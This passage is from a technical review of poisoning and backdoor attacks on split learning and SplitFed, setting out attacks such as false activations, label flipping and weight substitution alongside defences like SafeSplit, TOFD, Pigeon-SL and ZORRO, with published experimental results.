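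Krum measures each update's distance only to its nearest neighbours because malicious clients can work together. If the server used distances to all the other updates, some attackers could send extreme vectors to shift the group's centre, and another could send a vector at that false centre. Blanchard and colleagues note that this attack needs at least two attackers, so using all the distances would be enough against one.

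These rules limit the damage without eliminating it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that when a fraction α of clients is malicious and each client has n examples, the trimmed mean leaves an error of order α/√n in addition to the ordinary sampling error. Krum's guarantee requires the spread of honest gradients to be small compared with the length of the true gradient, which is harder to satisfy late in training, when the true gradient approaches zero. *EIFL* (2026) describes Krum, the median and Bulyan (which combines Krum with a kind of trimmed mean) as helpful but not effective enough.

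Differences between clients' data make the comparison even less reliable. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, its honest update may look like an outlier, and taking the median could discard information that only that hospital's data can provide. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such defences, includes methods that reduce the variation among honest updates before the server combines them. One of these methods mixes each update with its nearest neighbours.

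For attacks that only change labels, the plain average may be the better choice. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when clients' data differ enough, the average's error under such attacks is of the lowest achievable order. In its experiments, robust rules did not always do better than the average. A client that can only change labels is limited in how far it can push the average, so Blanchard and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply, while a robust rule still has the drawback of discarding unusual honest data.

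### Comparing updates in a chain

A server in sequential training could store the change each turn made to φ and look for outliers among the last M changes. But these changes started from different weights, so those from honest clients may also differ.

Two honest turns in the two-weight network illustrate the problem. A client that starts with both weights at 0.8 raises φ by 0.20 over a long turn. If the same client trains on the same data after the 79-step attack with false activations, it raises φ by only about 0.04, a fifth as much. It does most of its repair by moving γ from 0.8 to −0.83, a change the server cannot observe.

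Comparing updates can still be useful, since the malicious turn changed φ by about −2.04. An attack that has to move the server's weights far in an unusual direction can stand out even when honest updates vary a lot.

Rieger and colleagues tested this idea against backdoors in U-shaped training. They first adapted Krum to compare successive updates by their ordinary distance, but this did not remove the backdoor. Their defence, SafeSplit, also scores each turn by its distance to the nearest majority of recent turns, but it measures distance differently and adds a second measure, which tracks how the weights' orientation changes. SafeSplit reduced the success of the striped-background backdoor from 59.3 per cent to zero and lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points. A server can therefore detect a backdoor by comparing successive updates, if it uses the right measures.

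Choosing a single good update also has a greater downside in a chain. When Krum picks one of ten parallel updates, the server loses the other nine clients' work for that round. If it picked the state after the third of ten sequential turns, it would lose the seven later turns, including repairs made by honest clients. Rieger and colleagues therefore return to the latest state that passes their tests, not the one with the lowest score. They run the tests before the next client starts, because that client would otherwise train from a model altered by an undetected attack.

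Substitution is harder to catch this way. In the earlier example, the malicious client's turn leaves φ at 1, and only the γ it hands over, −1, is false. The server sees nothing suspicious until the honest successor drives φ almost to zero. A server checking for unusual changes in φ would then flag the successor as the attacker. Rolling back one turn would restore φ = 1 along with the same false γ.

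Planting a backdoor seems to require changing the server's layers, but an attacker who only wants to ruin accuracy doesn't need to change them. Under Rieger and colleagues' loss-maximising attack, the defended model was still 64 per cent accurate. However, that attack presumably changed φ and so left evidence that substitution does not leave.

### Speed and exposure

If sequential training makes one malicious client harder to contain, it helps to know what honest clients gain from it. Li and Lyu (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, compare the two schemes for whole models and show that their theory also covers sequential split learning. For strongly convex losses, the part of the error bound that comes from differences between clients' data is, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

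parallel: Lζ²/(μ²R²)

sequential: Lζ²/(μ²MR²)

R is the number of rounds, ζ measures how much the clients' gradients disagree at the shared optimum, and μ and L are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. The sequential bound is smaller by a factor of M. This comparison is per round. Both methods do the same total computation in a round, but a parallel round takes less time because the clients work simultaneously.

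In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each of the 500 clients held images from only one or two classes, and ten clients took part in each round. The table shows test accuracy in per cent when each client made 20 updates per turn.

| Classes per client | Network | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | VGG-9 | 62.0 | 72.6 |
| One | ResNet-18 | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| Two | VGG-9 | 78.9 | 82.2 |
| Two | ResNet-18 | 82.3 | 84.9 |

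The gap was large when each client held a single class and much smaller with two. In their later paper, Li and Lyu also tried five classes per client. The two methods then scored almost the same on CIFAR-10, with 83.5 per cent for parallel training and 84.7 per cent for sequential.

Li and Lyu explain this as a trade-off between the frequency and accuracy of updates. Parallel training updates the shared model once per round in a direction averaged over clients, while sequential training updates it after every client in a less accurate direction. When clients' data differ so much that even the averaged direction is poor, sequential training performs better because it updates more often.

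Averaging can also do better than sequential training. In one of their test problems, two clients have equally curved losses with optima at −1 and +1, so the shared optimum is zero. Averaging cancels the opposite pulls exactly. In a chain where each turn moves the weight 20 per cent of the way to the current client's optimum, the weight keeps swinging between −0.11 and +0.11. Li and Lyu acknowledge that the standard bounds may underestimate parallel training because they do not account for this benefit, and in their later paper they describe the comparison as still open.

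Sequential training applies each client's update in full instead of averaging it with the others, which could explain both its speed and its vulnerability to a malicious client. With equal learning rates, ten honest turns in the repair model cut the distance from the optimum to 11 per cent of its starting value, while one parallel round cuts it only to 80 per cent. Without averaging, δ also enters the model in full. But Li and Lyu tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the best rate for sequential training was smaller. In their later tests with two clients, they set the sequential rate to half the parallel rate, so that a round of either method had about the same total step size. Sequential training still performed better on most of those problems.

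Part of the speed must therefore come from something else. Each client computes its gradients at weights that already include its predecessors' updates, whereas parallel clients all start from the same older weights. Both this benefit and the spread of an attack depend on each client building on the previous one's result.

A smaller learning rate reduces some of the exposure. If ten sequential clients use a tenth of the parallel rate, the repair model gives ρ ≈ 0.978 per turn, and an attack through false activations or gradients adds only about 0.1δ. The peak distance falls from 1.12δ to 0.5δ, the same as with averaging. But the server can enforce the smaller rate only for φ, because a malicious client chooses its own step size for γ.

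Li and Lyu's experiments included no malicious clients, so these figures come only from the model. In the same model, a smaller learning rate makes substitution worse, because the malicious client can still shift γ by the full δ while each honest client's turn reduces the distance by only about 2 per cent. The peak rises from 1.12δ to 5δ.

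## What happens when only the client's layers are averaged

SplitFed keeps the cut layer but averages the clients' layers instead of passing them from one client to the next. Comparing it with sequential split learning therefore helps to separate the damage caused through this hand-over from the damage caused through the cut layer.

### Two ways to train the server half

Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues proposed the hybrid in *SplitFed* (2020) because clients in sequential split learning spend most of their time waiting. At the start of a round, every client receives the same client half γ. The clients then train at the same time, each exchanging activations and gradients with the main server as in ordinary split learning. When they finish, they upload their updated copies of γ to a separate machine, the fed server, which averages the copies and sends the result to every client.

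Thapa and colleagues describe two versions, which differ in how the main server trains its half, φ.

- In SFLV1, the main server trains a separate copy of φ for each client, in parallel, and averages the copies.
- In SFLV2, the main server has a single φ. It processes the activations one client after another, in random order, and updates φ after every pass. It never averages.

SFLV1 is close to federated averaging because, as Li and Lyu point out, each client and its copy of φ together train a full model. This requires more memory, since the server has to store a copy of φ for each client. SFLV2 averages only the client's layers and still trains the server half on one client's data after another, as in sequential split learning.

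Thapa and colleagues hoped SFLV2 would be more accurate than SFLV1. In seven tests with five clients, it beat SFLV1 five times, by up to 4.4 percentage points, but it was about five points worse when they trained the image classifier AlexNet on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They did not test poisoning, and their threat model assumes clients behave honestly during training.

Tirana and colleagues describe a third version, SplitFedV3, which averages only the server half, so false weights in one client's γ never reach another client. False activations can still affect every client through φ.

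### Tracing one false message

Suppose ten SplitFed clients train the two-weight network f(x) = φγx. Both weights start at 0.8, the input and target are 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and each client contributes one step. Nine clients are honest, and the tenth sends an activation of −0.8 instead of 0.8.

In SFLV1, the nine honest copies of φ rise to 0.8288 and the malicious client's copy falls to 0.6688. The average is 0.8128, which is 0.016 lower than it would have been without the attack.

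In SFLV2, all ten activations update the same φ, which would rise to 1.018 if all ten were honest. The false activation leaves φ 0.16 lower than an honest one would, and each later honest pass shrinks this gap by 6.4 per cent. φ ends the round at 0.858 if the server processes the malicious client last, and at 0.930 if it processes that client first.

The absolute damage is therefore 0.088 to 0.16 in SFLV2, against 0.016 in SFLV1. But SFLV2 takes ten full steps per round where SFLV1 takes one averaged step, so honest training also moves φ further. The attack removes 56 per cent of an honest round's progress in SFLV1 and between 41 and 73 per cent in SFLV2, so averaging φ mainly removes the dependence on order.

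False client weights have a different effect, because both versions average γ. If the malicious client uploads −0.8 while nine honest clients upload 0.8288, the new γ is 0.666. If the clients handed γ over in sequence instead, the next client would start from −0.8. As in federated averaging, the fed server still needs robust aggregation to limit the effect of a client that uploads exaggerated weights.

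Robust aggregation of γ does not protect SFLV2 from damage that arrives through φ. Suppose the malicious client's false activations have moved φ to −1.24, as in the 79-step attack described earlier. Nine honest clients then take one step each from γ = 0.8. The first receives a cut-layer gradient of 2.47, which lowers its γ to 0.553, and the ninth ends at 0.775. With an undamaged φ, all nine would have raised γ. The median of their uploads is also too low, because the honest clients share the same error and none of them is an outlier.

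| Route | Sequential split learning | SFLV2 | SFLV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False activations or labels change φ | Full strength | Full strength | Averaged |
| False client weights reach other clients | Full strength | Averaged | Averaged |
| Damaged φ distorts honest updates to γ | From the next turn | Later in the same round | From the next round, after averaging |

### Fewer layers to attack

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, were among the first to attack the hybrid, and concluded that it was harder to poison than federated learning. They used the version with a sequential server half and made 20 of the 100 clients malicious. The malicious clients knew the honest clients' updates to γ. Each averaged those updates and subtracted the largest multiple of their standard deviation that would get past the fed server's aggregation rule.

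Khan and colleagues expected SplitFed to do better because a client with fewer weights has less room to hide a harmful change. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and tried three positions for the cut. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Network and aggregation rule | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut | Federated learning |
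|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 14.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| VGG11, median | 6.8 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 9.1 | 29.4 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| AlexNet, median | 7.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 29.2 |
| FEMNIST network, trimmed mean | 0.0 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| FEMNIST network, median | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |

The paper's main result is that SplitFed lost a fifth as much accuracy under attack as federated learning did. This is roughly right for the shallow cut, where the two CIFAR-10 networks lost between a sixth and a third as much. But with the deep cut, VGG11 was almost as vulnerable as in federated learning.

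The share of weights that clients hold does not explain the damage well. In the standard VGG11 layout with one fully connected layer, the three cuts give clients about 1, 10 and 49 per cent of the weights. With about 10 per cent, the malicious clients did 87 per cent of the damage they did in federated learning under the trimmed mean. Everything the server half learns depends on the features from the early layers, so changing a small number of weights there can have a large effect.

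Khan and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients. Accuracy began to fall at 2 per cent and fell sharply at 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, AlexNet with the middle cut did no better than guessing. Even the smallest share meant two malicious clients, which could push the average in the same direction.

The malicious clients in Khan and colleagues' experiment did not tamper with their activations, so the experiment tested only attacks through the averaged client layers. Khan and colleagues suggested trying activation tampering next.

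### Label flipping by one client in five

Labels reach the server half without passing through the fed server. Ismail and Shukla tested label flipping in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, using a system that averages both halves, with 20 or 40 per cent of the clients malicious. They used ten clients for MNIST and five for a classifier that sorts electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings of heartbeats into five types. The 20 per cent setting in the ECG test therefore measures the effect of a single malicious client.

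In their strongest attack, malicious clients gave all their recordings the same label. The table shows the ECG classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Malicious clients | Client holds two convolutional layers | Client holds three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| 1 of 5 | 87.0 | About 75 |
| 2 of 5 | 33.9 | 26.5 |

One malicious client lowered the heartbeat classifier's accuracy by between two and 14 points. Adding a second far more than doubled the loss, and the classifier then assigned most heartbeats to a single type. The MNIST classifier was less affected. At the shallower of its two cuts, accuracy fell from 96.5 per cent to 95.9 with two malicious clients out of ten, and to 89.9 with four.

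Ismail and Shukla attribute the greater damage at deeper cuts to the extra layers the attacker controls. That explanation fits attacks that send false weights better than attacks that use false labels. A client that changes its labels but otherwise follows the protocol produces the same wrong gradients throughout the network wherever the cut is, so moving the cut should make no difference if the servers average both halves equally often. The reported difference may come from averaging the halves on different schedules, or from variation between runs.

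Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025) stress in the journal version, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, that the attacker needs no knowledge of the network. The attack in Khan and colleagues' experiments needed the honest clients' updates, which a lone malicious client would not normally have.

### Attacking both halves

Wan and colleagues objected that earlier work had underestimated SplitFed's weakness because it overlooked false activations as a way to poison φ. Their attack, MISA, replaces an activation vector a with

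a′ = 0.05a + 0.95ā − 1.5s

Here ā is the mean of the malicious clients' activations for the same label, and s is their entry-by-entry standard deviation. The false vectors cluster around a point 1.5 standard deviations below the class mean, which is far enough to mislead the server half but still within a plausible range. The small share of a keeps the vectors from being identical. Malicious clients also upload false weights for γ. They keep these weights no further from the honest clients' weights as a group than the most distant honest client's weights are.

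Again, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, but this time the servers applied robust aggregation to both halves. Wan and colleagues compared MISA with label flipping and with the attack that Khan and colleagues used. The last three columns give the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Label flipping | Earlier attack on γ | MISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
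| Krum | 52.1 | 6.9 | 42.1 | 15.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.8 | 7.1 | 27.8 | 33.0 |
| Median | 72.8 | 7.0 | 30.8 | 37.9 |

MISA beat the earlier attack by five to seven points under the trimmed mean and the median, but did much less damage under Krum. The comparison somewhat favours the earlier attack, because its malicious clients knew which rule the server used and MISA's did not. Even so, these results are stronger evidence that SplitFed is vulnerable than that activations are its main weakness. In the breakdown given earlier, false activations alone caused a drop of only five or six points. Combined with false weights, they added 15 points under the median and ten under Krum, but only three under the trimmed mean.

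Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, using a different attack called smash poisoning. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, the malicious client uses past gradients to push its activations in the direction that raises the loss. Wu and colleagues tried this alone and combined with false data, labels or weights. They found that most of the attacks could disrupt a trained model or kept lowering its accuracy after they stopped, including false weights alone and smash poisoning combined with false weights or flipped labels. This lasting damage suggests that honest clients do not always repair the network quickly, even without a hand-over.

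### Filtering activations from many clients

Two recent defences check activations before the server trains on them. Both assume that the servers average both halves.

HealSplit, Xie and Lyu's nearest-neighbour filter, pools the activation vectors from a round. It scores each vector by spreading weight along the links between neighbours, much as PageRank ranks web pages, and treats those with low scores as poisoned. A generator trained on the remaining vectors produces replacements, and a separate classifier accepts only those that match the label with high confidence.

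*TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) checks each class separately. The server summarises a client's activations for the class by their mean and spread, then measures how far this summary lies from a running summary of activations it has accepted before. It flags a client as suspicious if this distance is unusually large compared with the other clients'. The server then checks how much adding that client would shift the trusted group's activations. If the shift is larger than removing any one trusted client would cause, the server classifies the client as an attacker on that class. It discards only that client's most unusual examples of the class and keeps the rest of the client's data.

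Both papers ran tests on MNIST with a fifth of the clients malicious (two of ten for HealSplit and 20 of 100 for TOFD). The TOFD experiments also included HealSplit. The table shows accuracy in per cent when all clients had a similar mix of digits.

| Attack | No defence (10 clients) | HealSplit (10 clients) | No defence (100 clients) | HealSplit (100 clients) | TOFD (100 clients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
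| None | 96.9 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Altered inputs | 10.1 | 96.9 | 10.7 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| False weights | 44.7 | 96.0 | 18.6 | 91.9 | 94.0 |
| False activations | 96.9 | 96.8 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Flipped labels | 79.2 | 96.7 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 92.7 |
| Altered inputs and false activations | 9.2 | 93.9 | 10.7 | 80.3 | 85.8 |
| False weights and false activations | 68.2 | 92.4 | 65.7 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
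| Flipped labels and false activations | 64.8 | 93.9 | 43.0 | 49.5 | 83.7 |

Without a defence, false activations alone did little or no harm, as expected when the server averages φ. Averaging gave less protection when clients held different mixes of digits. In the TOFD experiments, the same attack caused a drop of 18.7 points with different mixes, compared with 3.7 points with similar data.

Combining attacks did not always make them stronger. False activations added to the damage from flipped labels, but accuracy without a defense was higher when the malicious clients sent both false weights and false activations than when they sent only false weights. Given the misalignment that Wan and colleagues describe, we would expect the opposite. The malicious clients in their study designed the two distortions more carefully, so the effect may depend on the attack.

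With HealSplit defending against flipped labels, accuracy was 96.7 per cent in the original experiment but 67.2 per cent in the later one. The later experiment used more clients, larger mini-batches and longer training, and the papers do not establish which change caused the drop. It is also unclear how filtering activations protects so well against false weights, which clients send directly to the fed server. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that malicious client halves can still contaminate the average. As a further remedy, they train a second model on the rejected activations and penalise the server half for making similar predictions, but this acts on φ and leaves the average of γ unchanged.

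When the data was uneven and attackers combined altered inputs with false activations, TOFD kept accuracy at 91.0 per cent with five malicious clients out of 100 and at 79.1 per cent with 25. In both papers, attackers that adjusted their activations to avoid detection lowered accuracy further.

These filters need activations from several clients at once. TOFD's initial check calculates

(W − median of all W) / (MAD / 0.6745)

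where W is a client's distance from the accepted activations and MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the distances vary between clients. With one active client, W equals the median and MAD is zero, so the result is 0/0. HealSplit has a similar difficulty. If every vector in the graph comes from the same malicious client, there is no honest cluster for the poisoned ones to stand apart from.

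A server could use either filter in SFLV2, even though it trains φ on one client after another. Thapa and colleagues specify that the server receives all the clients' activations together. Because the clients also begin the round with the same γ, the server can compare their activations before processing any of them. In sequential split learning, the server never receives a set of activations that it could compare in this way.

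### Separating the hand-over from the cut layer

Removing the hand-over most clearly benefits the client half. The next client no longer starts from false weights for γ, and the fed server can compare those weights with honest ones trained from the same start. The order of clients still matters, because one client can overwrite another's work through a sequential server half alone, as in Tirana and colleagues' experiment on forgetting.

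The cut layer prevents the malicious client from changing φ directly, which is why the shallow cuts protected SplitFed so well against false weights. But the server still has to train φ on whatever activations and labels the clients send, and averaging γ doesn't correct them.

A shallow cut may help much less in sequential split learning, where a malicious client can replace every weight in γ before handing it over to the next client. In Khan and colleagues' study, malicious clients had to get their false weights past a robust rule, and those weights were then averaged with honest ones. Without these limits, corrupting even one or two early layers can make all the later ones useless until honest clients retrain them.

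The size of each effect is uncertain because the published papers changed the SplitFed version, the attack and the aggregation rule together. A cleaner experiment would run the same attack from one malicious client in sequential split learning, SFLV2 and SFLV1, with the same network and data. The difference between sequential training and SFLV2 would then mostly reflect the hand-over, and the difference between SFLV2 and SFLV1 would show the effect of clients updating the server half in turn.

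## Defences that do not depend on parallel updates

A server that trains one client at a time has no simultaneous updates to compare. It can instead test the resulting model on examples it trusts, compare its own layers with earlier copies, require the client to prove that it ran a check, or compare each message with a running average. SecureSplit, published in January 2026, does not suit this setting because, like HealSplit and TOFD, it filters activations that several clients send together.

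### Separate groups and a shared test

Park and colleagues propose Pigeon-SL, a defence that replaces one long chain of clients with several short ones. The server chooses N, the largest number of malicious clients it wants to tolerate, and randomly divides the clients into N + 1 equal groups. With 12 clients and N = 3, there are four groups of three.

1. All four groups start from the same γ and φ, and the server keeps a separate copy of φ for each group.
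2. The three clients in a group take turns, exactly as in ordinary split learning.
3. The last client in each group runs a set of shared, labelled examples through its client half and sends the activations to the server. The server, which gave these examples to every client before training, uses the group's copy of φ to complete the predictions and compute the average loss.
4. The server keeps the model with the lowest loss and discards the other three.
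5. The server draws new groups, and the last client of the chosen group hands its γ to the first client of every new group.

Three malicious clients can spoil at most three of the four groups, so at least one group contains only honest clients. The server doesn't need to know which clients are malicious. With random grouping, the three malicious clients have a 49 per cent chance of landing in three different groups, which leaves exactly one honest group. To tolerate a single malicious client, the server needs only two groups of six.

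The last client could pass this test and then hand over different weights. To catch this, the first client of each new group runs the shared examples through the γ it received and sends the activations to the server before training. The server compares them with the activations the last client sent. At least one of the N + 1 receiving clients is honest, and if that client received false weights, the server will detect a mismatch, return to the previous round and choose a different group. The same comparison exposes a last client that made up good activations in step 3, because an honest receiver cannot reproduce them from the weights.

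However, a mismatch does not show which client lied, because a malicious receiver can send false activations to cast doubt on an honest predecessor. Park and colleagues do not explain how the server would settle the dispute. If it discarded the group after every mismatch, one malicious client could repeatedly make it throw away good training. The last round has no successors, so the clients would need to run the check once more before using the final γ. Matching activations on the shared examples also do not prove the weights behave the same way on other inputs, such as images with a trigger.

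### The cost of discarding groups

With four groups, Pigeon-SL keeps 237 of the 948 updates in an MNIST round. Pigeon-SL+, the faster variant, gives the chosen group three more passes, which brings the total back to 948. The table applies Park and colleagues' cost formulas to their MNIST setting, with 12 clients, 5,000 images per client and 3,000 shared examples. The shared examples count twice for each group, once for the loss and once for the substitution check.

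| Method | Examples clients process per round | Transfers of γ per round | Updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split learning | 60,000 | 12 | 948 |
| Pigeon-SL, N = 1 | 72,000 | 12 | 474 |
| Pigeon-SL+, N = 1 | 102,000 | 18 | 948 |
| Pigeon-SL, N = 3 | 84,000 | 12 | 237 |
| Pigeon-SL+, N = 3 | 129,000 | 21 | 948 |

The groups can train in parallel if the server has enough capacity. A Pigeon-SL round with N = 3 then takes about as long as three turns, plus the tests. Pigeon-SL+ adds nine more turns in sequence, so its round takes about as long as an ordinary one.

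The extra passes weaken the defence because they come after the server has chosen a group, and the cost formulas include no further test. A malicious client in the chosen group could behave well during the first pass and attack during the other three. Every group in the next round, including the honest one, would then start from the damaged model.

### An honest group exists, but the server may not choose it

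The counting argument guarantees that one group is honest, but not that this group has the lowest loss. For example, a malicious client may train first in its group, and the two honest clients after it may repair most of the damage. Park and colleagues accept this outcome because they consider a model with a lower loss better, whatever the clients intended.

Choosing the group whose model has the lowest loss on the shared examples is reasonable if the only concern is accuracy and those examples represent the task well. It gives little protection against backdoors, because a backdoored model can still have the lowest loss on clean examples. A malicious client also has its own copy of the shared examples, so it could train on them to lower its group's loss without improving the model on other data.

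Suitable examples may also be hard for the server to obtain. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the shared set contained 3,000 images, more than the 2,500 each client held. Hospitals that use split learning because they cannot pool patient records may not have a comparable set to share.

Park and colleagues also prove that the average squared norm of the gradient over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so training approaches a point where the gradient is zero. This convergence theorem assumes that each client's mini-batch gradient equals the true gradient of its own loss on average, with limited variance. A client that reverses its gradients violates this assumption, so the theorem seems at first not to apply to such attacks, which it should cover.

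The proof, however, needs the assumption only for the honest group. It compares the chosen model with that group's model:

true loss of chosen model = measured loss of chosen model ≤ measured loss of honest group = true loss of honest group

The inequality holds because the server chooses the lowest measured loss. A standard analysis of honest training then bounds the last term. Gradients from malicious clients do not appear in that analysis, so the bound holds whatever values they take.

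The first equality is harder to justify. It requires the activations in step 3 to come from the weights that the next clients receive, so it depends on the substitution check. Even if every client reports honestly, the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be lower than the true loss. Park and colleagues omit a proof for Pigeon-SL+ because they expect it to be similar, but the comparison above does not cover the extra passes.

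Both variants trained stably on MNIST with three malicious clients, under each of the three attacks. On CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients, both learned despite activation tampering, which had stopped the undefended classifier from learning. They also learned faster than a version of SplitFed that used the same grouping and selection. Park and colleagues plot these results without stating accuracies.

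Pigeon-SL+ became slower and less accurate as the number of malicious clients rose. The groups also shrank, to two clients each when nine of the 20 CIFAR-10 clients were malicious, so the extra attackers may not explain the whole decline. The experiments did not test substituted weights, invented validation activations or a client that attacked only after its group had been chosen.

### Rolling back to an earlier server half

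SafeSplit needs no shared examples, because the server judges each turn by how it changed φ. With ten clients, the server stores φ after each of the last ten turns. Before the next client starts, the server gives each of those turns two scores.

To compute the frequency score, the server starts with the change in φ during each turn. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of cosine waves, and keeps only the low frequencies, which describe broad patterns across the table. Then, for each turn, it adds up the distances to the six turns nearest to it.

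Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to produce a high score because planting behaviour that contradicts what the model learned from honest clients requires large changes. They also cite research suggesting that new behaviour mainly affects low frequencies. The meaning of "low frequency" is somewhat arbitrary here, because reordering the units of a fully connected layer, with matching changes to its neighbours, would alter the frequencies without altering any prediction. However, the order stays the same during training, so the server can still compare turns.

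The rotation score measures changes in direction. The server arranges the weights in a table and uses the row and column averages to give each weight a pair of coordinates. It converts each pair to an angle and records how far each angle moved during the turn. A turn scores highly if its angles moved very differently from those in most other turns. Rieger and colleagues chose angles partly because a client can change the size of an update through its learning rate or loss function.

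The server accepts a turn only if its score is among the six lowest of the ten on both measures. It checks the newest turn first and works backwards until it finds one that passes. Six turns pass each test, so at least two pass both, and the server always has a state to return to. The next client continues from that turn's φ and the client layers that trained with it, so each client signs its layers and passes them on with those of earlier clients. The server doesn't ban clients whose turns it rejects.

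SafeSplit assumes that malicious clients are a minority, at most four out of ten, so it can tolerate one malicious client if there are at least four clients. But because of the ranking, four stored turns fail each test even when nobody attacks. If honest scores fell in random order, a new honest turn would pass both tests between 20 and 60 per cent of the time. In a run without an attack, however, SafeSplit lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only modestly, from 69.3 to 66.6 per cent after 50 rounds.

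The table gives the results with two malicious clients out of ten. The last column compares clean accuracy with that of the undefended model under the same attack.

| Dataset and trigger | Backdoor success with SafeSplit (%) | Clean accuracy with SafeSplit (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 0.0 | 62.7 | −3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 0.3 | 66.4 | −0.2 |
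| MNIST, rectangle | 0.0 | 98.8 | +0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 3.4 | 84.6 | +1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 0.1 | 76.5 | −0.3 |
| GTSRB, rectangle | 0.6 | 63.7 | +5.7 |

The striped-background backdoor also failed completely on all four CIFAR-10 networks, with five to 20 clients and three different mixes of data. Clean accuracy fell most on VGG11, which scored 43.0 per cent, 6.7 points below the undefended model under the same attack. Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked, and backdoor success remained at zero.

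These tests provide less evidence about attacks that only lower accuracy, which Rieger and colleagues consider easy to detect and outside the scope of the paper. In an appendix, they report that SafeSplit reduced the success of the class-swapping attack from 22.7 to 3.8 per cent, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. Under the loss-maximising attack, the defended model was 64 per cent accurate, compared with 66.6 per cent without an attack, but there is no undefended result for comparison, so it is unclear how much damage SafeSplit prevented.

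The gap between honest and malicious scores narrowed as the model approached its final accuracy, so Rieger and colleagues recommend stopping training at that point. A client that waits until the last round may therefore be harder to tell from an honest one, and few honest turns would remain to repair the damage.

The larger gap in the defence is that the server never sees γ or, in the U-shaped version, ψ. A client can leave φ normal and then hand over false weights, as in the earlier example where φ stayed at 1 and γ became −1. The client's signature shows who sent the weights, but not that they came from training.

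SafeSplit's main storage requirement is one copy of the server half per client. For ten clients, these copies total about 112 million weights with ResNet-18 and 668 million with the larger network used for CIFAR-100. In tests with five to 30 clients, the time for each check grew in proportion to the number of clients.

### Proof that a client ran the check

*ZORRO* describes a defence for the layers SafeSplit cannot inspect. It applies to the U-shaped version of split learning, where the client holds the first and last layers. Sharing these layers would reveal the whole model to the server, so each client checks them itself and proves that it did so correctly.

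A client receives three recent checkpoints of the first and last layers and a pointer to the one it should train from. The server loads the matching φ. After training, the client adds its own checkpoint and scores all four. The score is the sum of the absolute low-frequency values in the update that produced the checkpoint, so larger updates generally score higher. The client removes the highest-scoring checkpoint and points the next client to the lowest-scoring one.

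To keep training moving forward, the client first multiplies the newest score by 0.7 and divides the oldest by 0.7. Suppose all four updates score 10. The adjusted scores, from oldest to newest, are 14.3, 10, 10 and 7, so the client removes the oldest checkpoint and the next client trains from the newest. If the newest update scored 30 instead, its adjusted score would be 21 and the client would remove its checkpoint. If it scored 17, its adjusted score would be 11.9, so its checkpoint would stay on the list but the next client would start from another. In this example, the next client uses the newest checkpoint as long as its update scores less than about 43 per cent above the others.

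The client sends its proof to both the server and its successor, so a malicious successor cannot approve or reject it alone. The proof establishes three things:

- The checkpoints match the hashes, or digital fingerprints, that clients have already given the server.
- The client calculated their frequencies and scores correctly.
- The client correctly identified the highest and lowest scores.

Calculating the frequencies inside the proof would be slow, so the client proves a random check of the result instead. For example, to check a matrix product C = AB, a verifier can choose a random vector r and compare Cr with A(Br). This avoids multiplying A by B, and a wrong C is unlikely to pass repeated checks. The random check made the frequency step in *ZORRO* about 100 times faster.

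The proof does not show how the client obtained its weights. A client can use wrong labels, send false activations, alter gradients or skip training, and still give a valid proof that it scored the resulting weights correctly. The defence can therefore detect these attacks only through the score.

The score detects crude substitution well. Changing γ from 1 to −1 produces an update of size 2, far larger than an honest turn would produce near the optimum. But the score can miss damage to the server half. In the earlier 79-step attack, the client kept γ at 0.8 while its false activations drove φ to about −1.24. Since γ did not change, the update to the client's layers was zero, which gives the lowest possible score. A rule like this one would therefore choose that checkpoint, and the server would load the damaged φ with it. *ZORRO* describes server-side defences as complementary, and SafeSplit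 could inspect φ here.

Unlike SafeSplit, this defence does not assume that most clients are honest, but it needs at least one clean checkpoint at the start. The system can get one from a pretrained model, from training on a small clean dataset, or from an initial round in which every client trains separately from the same random weights. Each later turn adds one checkpoint and removes one. If the client always removes the new checkpoint when it is poisoned, a clean checkpoint remains. Cryptography cannot guarantee this removal, because it cannot make a poisoned update score higher than a clean one. The threat model assumes that attackers preserve the model's accuracy to avoid notice, so it excludes a client that wants to ruin the model.

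The experiments usually started from a model that had completed three rounds of honest training. The table shows the results when a fifth of the clients were malicious. Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 87 and 100 per cent of the time. The removal rate is the share of turns in which a client removed a poisoned checkpoint when the list contained one.

| Dataset | Backdoor success with ZORRO (%) | Same measure without an attack (%) | Clean accuracy with ZORRO (%) | Removal rate (%) |
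|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 73.0 | 86.1 |
| MNIST | 37.0 | 0.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
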